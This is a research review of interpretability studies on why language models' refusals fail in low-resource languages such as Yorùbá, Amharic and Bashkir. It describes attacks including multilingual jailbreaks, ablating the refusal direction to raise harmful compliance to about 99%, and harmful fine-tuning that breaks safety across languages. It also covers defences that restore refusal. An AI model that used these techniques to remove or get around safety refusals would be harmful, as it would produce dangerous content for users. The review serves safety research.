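Upadhayay and Behzadan changed the models' training and the language of the requests, but they didn't alter hidden states in the last layers to see whether refusal returned. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) provide the best later evidence for a link between harm and language at that depth. They did intervene on hidden states, but not in models that had just learned a new language.

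They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in eight languages. At each layer, they used sparse autoencoders, as LOCA does, to find the five directions that best predicted a harmful reply and the five that best identified the language of the prompt. To measure how far the two sets overlap, they took each harm direction $a_i$, found its highest cosine similarity with any language direction $b_j$, and averaged the results:

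$$D = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\max_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

If the five highest similarities are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, then $D$ is 0.3. In the last third of the layers, the average was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, higher than in the earlier layers, but in Gemma it fell to about 0.1. Harm and language are therefore related late in the network in two of the models, but this isn't a general property of language models.

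Upadhyaya and Sikdar then removed the five harm directions for Hindi while the models wrote the first 100 tokens of each reply. They did this at the layer where these directions best predicted harm (layer 26 in Llama). All three models gave fewer harmful replies. Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less Hindi, but Gemma continued to write in Hindi.

We would expect the Llama result if the components that help Llama write Hindi near the end of the network also help it give harmful answers. But Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed harm directions and observed a change of language. To test whether the language switch bypasses refusal, they would need to change only the language and observe whether the model refuses. Some of the effect may also be damage to the text, since only 76% of Llama's replies and 79% of Qwen's were still highly fluent, compared with 95% of Gemma's.

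Another of their experiments conflicts with the idea that safety needs English in the last layers. At layer 18 of Llama, they strengthened the directions associated with harmless replies in German. Harmful replies fell by 12 percentage points, but the share of text in German fell by only about six. Llama had become safer while still switching to German in its last layers. The measure counted all harmless replies, not only refusals, so it doesn't show that they were all refusals in German.

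A change of language also didn't guarantee a large change in safety. At layer 19 of each model, Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the directions for harmless Vietnamese replies and replaced the harm directions for Vietnamese with those for Chinese. In Qwen, the share of text in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, but in Llama it hardly changed. The rate of harmful replies fell by two to six percentage points in all three models.

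With safety directions unrelated to language, the replies stayed in Vietnamese and harmful replies fell by 12.4% in relative terms, compared with 20.4% in the version that also affected language. The directions that overlap with language may therefore contribute to safety, but more than half of the improvement remained when the model didn't change language.

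## Where refusal is lost in other languages

As with other jailbreaks, a model that refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili may not recognise the harm, or may recognise it and still not refuse. Both steps may also work, but too weakly to stop the model from answering.

Refusal rates can't distinguish between these accounts. In this example with invented numbers, $h$ is how strongly the model registers harm, $w$ is how strongly it converts that signal into a refusal, and the model refuses when $wh$ is above 5.

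| Case | $h$ | $w$ | $wh$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 1 | 10 | Refuses |
| Swahili, harm not recognised | 1 | 1 | 1 | Answers |
| Swahili, harm recognised but refusal not produced | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | Answers |
| Swahili, both weak | 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | Answers |

To tell the three Swahili cases apart, researchers have to look inside the model, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they measure there.

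### A refusal direction for many languages

The best evidence that languages share a refusal mechanism comes from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025). They translated Arditi and colleagues' requests into 13 languages and computed a refusal direction by the same method. Removing the English direction made models from four families comply with far more harmful requests in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases.

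Even in Yorùbá, where Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests, removing the English refusal direction raised compliance to 87%. The model's refusals in Yorùbá apparently often relied on the same direction as those in English.

However, Wang and colleagues computed each direction only from harmful requests for which refusal tokens were more probable than all other first tokens combined. The directions therefore reflect only requests the model was already inclined to refuse. They can be the same in every language even if most harmful requests in Yorùbá never activate them.

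Wang and colleagues attribute models' continued answering of those requests to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which compares each hidden state's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score of 1 means clear separation and 0 means overlap.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, complied (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, separation | Gemma-2-9B, complied (%) | Gemma-2-9B, separation |
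|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Yorùbá | 82.9 | 0.32 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

The explanation fits Gemma but not Llama. Llama separated harmful from harmless requests better in Yorùbá than in German, yet it complied with 83% of the harmful ones in Yorùbá and 3.5% in German. Poor separation can't be the whole reason Llama failed to refuse harmful requests in Yorùbá.

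Yorùbá is also the only clearly low-resource language in this set. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with after each direction was removed.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
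|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The model already complied with so many Bashkir and Tajik requests that removing any direction could not raise compliance much. Ivanova therefore divides each increase by the largest increase possible. For the English direction in Bashkir, this gives (97.7 − 87.9) / (100 − 87.9), or 0.81, so removing that direction had a strong effect there too.

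The Bashkir and Tajik directions were much less effective. The Tajik direction still raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, so Ivanova's conclusion that the two directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language is too strong for Tajik. A direction from a language in which the model seldom refuses may be a noisy estimate, because there are few refused requests to compute it from.

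Ivanova also added the English direction to see whether it would restore refusal. Compliance fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Since adding the direction restored refusal for many of the Bashkir and Tajik requests, the model had failed to refuse those because the signal was too weak. The rest may need a larger addition, or a later step in the model may also have failed.

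### Safety weights shared across languages

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2025) found that harmful fine-tuning in one language made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B unsafe in all nine languages they tested. They then estimated how much each changed weight contributed to harmful replies in each language, and kept the top 20% for each.

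If safety were specific to each language, these sets of weights should overlap little. Two random sets would share 20%. In the Qwen model fine-tuned in English, the English set shared 90.5% of its weights with the Italian set and 61.5% with the Arabic set, but only 36.2% with a set for harmless English instructions.

The overlap was less impressive when a weight had to be in the sets of all five languages tested. In the Qwen model fine-tuned in Chinese, 40.7% of the weights met this condition, compared with a 36.9% overlap between the Chinese set and the set for harmless instructions. The comparison is strict, though, because a weight had to be in five sets to count toward the first figure and only two to count toward the second.

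Poppi and colleagues also copied the shared weights from a fine-tuned Llama model into the original one. Harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 38.1% in English and from 9.5% to 27.0% in Bengali, so changing these weights was enough to weaken safety in several languages. But when the researchers kept these weights fixed and repeated the fine-tuning, the model still became unsafe through changes to other weights.

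These results fit a shared mechanism, but they come mostly from languages in which the models already refused well. Even if the mechanism is shared, a request in a low-resource language may not activate it.

One of the tests used a Llama-3.1 model that other developers had fine-tuned on Turkish instructions. The model gave harmful answers to only 0.9% of English requests and 2.9% of Turkish ones. So adding a language by fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusal, although Llama had probably seen far more Turkish before the fine-tuning than Newari, the language added in the new-language study.

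### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion from the universal direction. They studied Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi (a language of Ghana) in models of seven to eight billion parameters. For each language $\ell$, they took the difference $r_\ell$ between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, and measured how much of the English difference $r_{\text{en}}$ it contains:

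$$\text{retained} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}} = 100 \times \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_\ell)\,\frac{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert}$$

The second form separates two reasons a score can be low: the difference can point in the wrong direction or be too short. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine similarity was 0.46 and the Swahili difference was about 0.59 times as long as the English one, so the score is 27%. The table gives the percentage scores at layer 16 for directly translated requests.

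| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, every score is below 10%, and more than half are negative. Scores were similar when native speakers rewrote the requests to suit local culture and usage, so stilted translation is unlikely to be the main cause.

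The score can be low even when the model has recognised the harm. Suppose the English difference is (4, 0) and the Twi difference is (0, 4). The retained signal is zero, even though the model separates harmful from harmless requests equally well in both languages. Oppong and colleagues found a possible case of this in Mistral. A classifier trained on English rated harmful Swahili requests as fairly likely to be unsafe, although the Swahili difference pointed slightly away from the English one. In one example, Mistral gave a coherent harmful answer in Swahili, so it must have understood the request.

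Layer 16 may also be a poor layer to examine. Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar across languages around layer 12. In Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova found almost no similarity between the Bashkir and English directions at layer 30, but more around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction was most similar to the English one around layers 20 to 25.

Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that splitting words into many tokens may distort the states, especially in Amharic. They also had no comparison language with moderate resources and good safety training, so we don't know what score to expect when refusal works. If French scored only 30% in the same models, Swahili's 27% would not be unusually low.

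### Easy and hard comparisons

Aziz and colleagues make the best case that models recognise harm in low-resource languages but don't act on it. In their experiments, refusal fell by half from high- to low-resource languages, yet the harmfulness direction from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource ones. They then used a classifier to decide when to add this direction. After a little calibration in the target language, the models refused harmful requests more selectively in most of the model and language combinations tested.

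This can be true even if little of the English signal remains, because harmful and harmless requests can be separated whenever their scores don't overlap, however small the gap. Suppose harmless requests score 0 and harmful ones 10 in English, and the model refuses above 5. In Swahili, harmless requests score between 0 and 0.5 and harmful ones between 1 and 1.5. A classifier that ranks requests by score would be perfect in both languages, with an AUC of 1. But the average difference in Swahili is only a tenth of the English one, and the model would refuse none of the harmful requests.

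Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts may be misleading. If all the harmful prompts are about crime and all the harmless ones are about cooking, a classifier can tell them apart by topic or style. They therefore trained classifiers on English hidden states and tested them in nine other languages on two sets of prompts. The easy set compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The hard set, from XSTest, compared harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful.

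The table shows the AUC for some of these languages, including both sets for Qwen2.5-7B and the hard set for Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model.

| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

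On the hard set, the English classifier was barely better than guessing in Amharic and much less reliable in Telugu and Swahili than in English. This is the best evidence that models recognise harm poorly in some languages, and it weakens the argument that they recognise harm just as well after translation. It is consistent with the finding that strengthening the harm signal restores refusals, because a weak signal may still be usable.

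Translation quality is the obvious alternative explanation. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same similarity score, but between the easy and hard sets, the AUC in Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

That control may miss the most important errors. Many XSTest prompts depend on a single ambiguous word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. If the translation uses the word for killing a person, a harmless prompt may become harmful or meaningless, even though most of the characters still match after back-translation.

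Tokenisation could also contribute. Qwen used about eight tokens per English word for Telugu and one for Mandarin. When Balani and Panda accounted for both tokenisation and translation quality, the relationship between resource level and the fall in AUC was no longer statistically significant. Nine languages are too few to separate these factors. Tokenisation isn't a complete explanation, because Qwen used about as many tokens for Hindi as for Amharic but lost far less accuracy in Hindi.

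They also used a different layer for each set, choosing whichever gave the best English result. In Qwen this was layer 13 of 28 for the easy set and layer 23 for the hard set. Hidden states may be more specific to one language by layer 23, which would make an English classifier transfer less well regardless of the prompts. Testing both sets at both layers would show how much the choice of layer matters.

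A further doubt is that Balani and Panda intended to measure whether the model recognizes harm, but their classifier read the hidden state at the last token before the reply. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states there reflect the decision to refuse, while harmfulness shows more clearly at the end of the instruction. The classifier may therefore have lost the refusal signal in Amharic rather than the harmfulness signal. Repeating the hard comparison at the end of the instruction would help distinguish the first account from the second.

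The studies differ in the languages they cover as well as in their measurements. The direction was most consistent across languages that models had learned well, and the weakest results came from languages such as Amharic and Bashkir. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports a related limit on training, finding that safety examples in high-resource languages contain useful knowledge that doesn't reliably carry over to other languages unless training also includes examples in those languages.

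### Counting the failures in 18 languages

*Minionese* tries to classify the failures. It tests Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, and pairs each harmful request with a harmless version of similar length and structure. A failure is "upstream" if the harmfulness signal is too weak, "downstream" if the model represents the harm but suppresses refusal, and "mixed" if the harmfulness and refusal signals are both weak.

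Most of the failures were mixed. A few were upstream, all in the lowest-resource languages, and none were downstream. At face value, this favors the third account and counts against a late failure of refusal, which should produce downstream failures.

But the categories don't match the three accounts exactly. *Minionese* says that in a typical mixed failure, the model has a usable representation of harm, but it doesn't move the state far enough along the refusal direction. Aziz and colleagues would probably call that recognised harm without refusal. Whether a failure counts as "mixed" or "downstream" then depends on where one sets the threshold for a weak signal.

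*Minionese* gives a threshold of 0.95 for every layer. On its best direction, the average gap between harmful and harmless English requests was 9.7 in Qwen but only 2.8 in Llama. If the threshold applies to the same scale, it is about a tenth of the gap in Qwen and a third of the gap in Llama.

Other results in the benchmark support the idea of two kinds of failure. Classifiers for harm had an AUC of at least 0.85 in the first three of the benchmark's four resource levels, which include Swahili, but their AUC approached 0.5, the level of chance, in the late layers for Yorùbá and Zulu. Models may therefore recognise harm in Swahili without refusing, and barely recognise it in Zulu.

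These classifiers were trained on prompts in the language they were tested on, whereas Balani and Panda trained theirs only in English. The model could therefore represent harm clearly in Swahili, along a direction that a classifier trained in English can't use. But a classifier trained in Swahili can also learn which words appear in the harmful prompts, and matching the prompts' sentence structure doesn't prevent that.

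The angle between the direction for harm in English and in another language was 40–65° for high-resource languages and 85–90° for the lowest-resource ones, where 90° means no similarity. Part of this angle may be noise, because with 385 pairs of prompts and thousands of dimensions, two classifiers trained on different English prompts could also differ considerably. There is no comparison of two such English classifiers to show how much.

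The harm signal also had no consistent relationship with the refusal signal across models. Languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal in Aya (correlation of −0.79) and Llama (−0.68), but a stronger one in Qwen (0.53). The same explanation may not hold for every model.

*Minionese*, a workshop paper, doesn't test its classification by intervening on the models. Its measurements also stop at the end of the prompt, so they can't detect a refusal that fails once the model starts to reply.

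### From harm to refusal in Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan tracked refusal through the replies of Sarvam-30B, a model designed for English and Indian languages. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18, and all but the first are mixture-of-experts layers. In these layers, the feed-forward part consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token.

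Kompella and Mahajan used pairs of harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11, the English harm direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with those of the five Indian languages. A classifier could identify the language of a request almost perfectly at layers 1 and 18, but only 40% of the time at layer 11. The middle of the network therefore represents harm similarly across these languages.

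The English difference had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the others. By Oppong and colleagues' measure, the Indian languages would retain about 53–60% of the English signal. That is still far more than the African languages retained, so the choice of formula can't explain the whole conflict. Sarvam's training in Indian languages probably matters more.

Kompella and Mahajan compared refused and answered requests at the point where the model outputs its verdict. The difference between them grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, but its average cosine similarity with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. They conclude that the model produces the refusal in later layers, along a direction nearly unrelated to harm.

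The growth in the difference may exaggerate how late the change is, because hidden states tend to get longer in later layers and are unusually long at layer 18. The two directions also come from different token positions, so a low similarity between them is less surprising.

Recognition of harm is also partly related to whether the model refuses. At layer 9, refused requests were 0.95 standard deviations further along the harm direction than answered ones. Kompella and Mahajan call this difference weak, but it is substantial. Given this and the shorter differences in Indian languages, the third account could also hold alongside the second, which is theirs.

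### One push and many

Kompella and Mahajan then tested whether a stronger harm signal leads to refusal. They added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and used the logit lens to follow the log-probability of a refusal token through the remaining layers.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the addition | −6.05 | −10.60 | −17.51 | −38.39 |
| With the addition | −4.35 | −8.98 | −16.89 | −39.70 |
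| Change | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

Compared with the run without the addition, the refusal token was about 5.5 times as probable at layer 10 and about five times as probable at layer 12, but only about a quarter as probable at the output.

By contrast, adding the same direction at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50–78%) and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length restored refusal in about 13% of cases. In a separate comparison of layers, adding the direction restored refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14.

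These interventions are good evidence that a stronger harm signal in the first half of the network can cause refusal. Kompella and Mahajan also conclude that the model's refusal develops over many tokens rather than in a single pass through the layers. The evidence for this is weaker because the two experiments measured different outcomes. One measured the probability of a single token, and the other counted refusals in finished replies.

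At the output, the refusal token had a probability of only about $2 \times 10^{-17}$ even without the added direction. The model was almost certain to write something else at that position, so adding the direction once could have influenced a later refusal without making that token likely. A fairer test would add the direction at one token, let the model finish its reply and check whether it refuses.

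Even without the addition, the refusal token became steadily less probable from layer 10 to the output. As with "cannot" in Llama's refusals, this fall alone doesn't show that the late layers suppress refusal.

### English safety words before the verdict

When Sarvam responded to requests in Indian languages, the logit lens also showed English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9. This could be direct evidence that the model recognises harm in English before it answers in Hindi. If the same words appeared when it complied, they would support the second account, because the model would have recognised the harm and answered anyway.

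Kompella and Mahajan don't report these readings separately for refused and answered requests. The words may therefore come mainly from refusals, and if so, they would be weak evidence of why the model complies.

The model also wrote 90–95% of its reasoning in English letters, even when the request was in an Indian language. English words in the middle layers are expected when the text is in English, so they don't show that the model would use English as a pivot if it had to reason in Hindi. An informative comparison would use harmful requests in one language, read the same positions before the verdict, and separate the runs that end in refusal from those that don't.

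### A component that direct attribution missed

If the model produces its refusals in the late layers, components in those layers may also prevent them. Kompella and Mahajan looked for such components in Sarvam using direct logit attribution and a second method that multiplies each component's output by the gradient of the refusal token's logit. The gradient measures how much the logit would change if the output changed slightly.

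Under both methods, the experts in layer 18 pushed toward refusal, while attention in the same layer pushed against it. Their contributions to the logit were +2.5 and −2.0 with direct attribution, and +9.5 and −8.9 with the gradient method.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second mixture-of-experts model, direct attribution assigned almost no effect to attention, but the gradient method assigned −10.2 to an attention component in layer 40. Experts in layer 47, the last layer, contributed +10.2.

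Kompella and Mahajan don't explain the disagreement, but the difference between the methods suggests a reason. Let $w$ be the unembedding vector of the refusal token, $z$ its logit and $u_k$ the output of component $k$. Leaving out normalisation, the gradient method gives

$$\nabla_{u_k} z \cdot u_k = w\cdot u_k + \sum_{j>k} w\cdot\left(\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial u_k}\,u_k\right)$$

The first term is direct logit attribution, which leaves out effects that pass through later components. The sum over every later component $j$ adds those effects. If attention in layer 40 opposes refusal mainly by changing what later layers write, only the gradient method will detect it. The experts in layer 47 have no later layers to act through, so direct attribution can detect them more easily.

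The gradient method predicts the effect of a small change and may be wrong about a large one, so an intervention is a better test. When Kompella and Mahajan halved the output of attention in Sarvam's layer 18, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only one of 35 harmless ones. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by just 9%. For Qwen3, they report that weakening the opposing component did not worsen perplexity, but they do not report how many refusals it restored.

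The Sarvam result is the closest these studies come to a safeguard failing in the last layers. It comes from one model, and a language model judged whether the replies were refusals. The judge agreed with a keyword-based method in 38 of 39 cases, but humans did not check the judgments on a large scale. Some of the other tests were also very small, including one with six requests.

Kompella and Mahajan compared the ten experts most strongly associated with harm in English with the ten for each Indian language. At layer 11 the average overlap was 0.43, about the same as when two lists of ten share six experts (six out of 14 different experts in total). At layer 18 it had dropped to 0.03, no more than chance. The late layers may therefore process harm differently in each language, and this processing could fail in one language alone.

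That pattern is a correlation, and the opposing attention component may be unrelated to the change of language. A researcher could test for a connection by halving the component's output while the model answers in Hindi and checking whether refusals return in Hindi or only when the reply changes to English.
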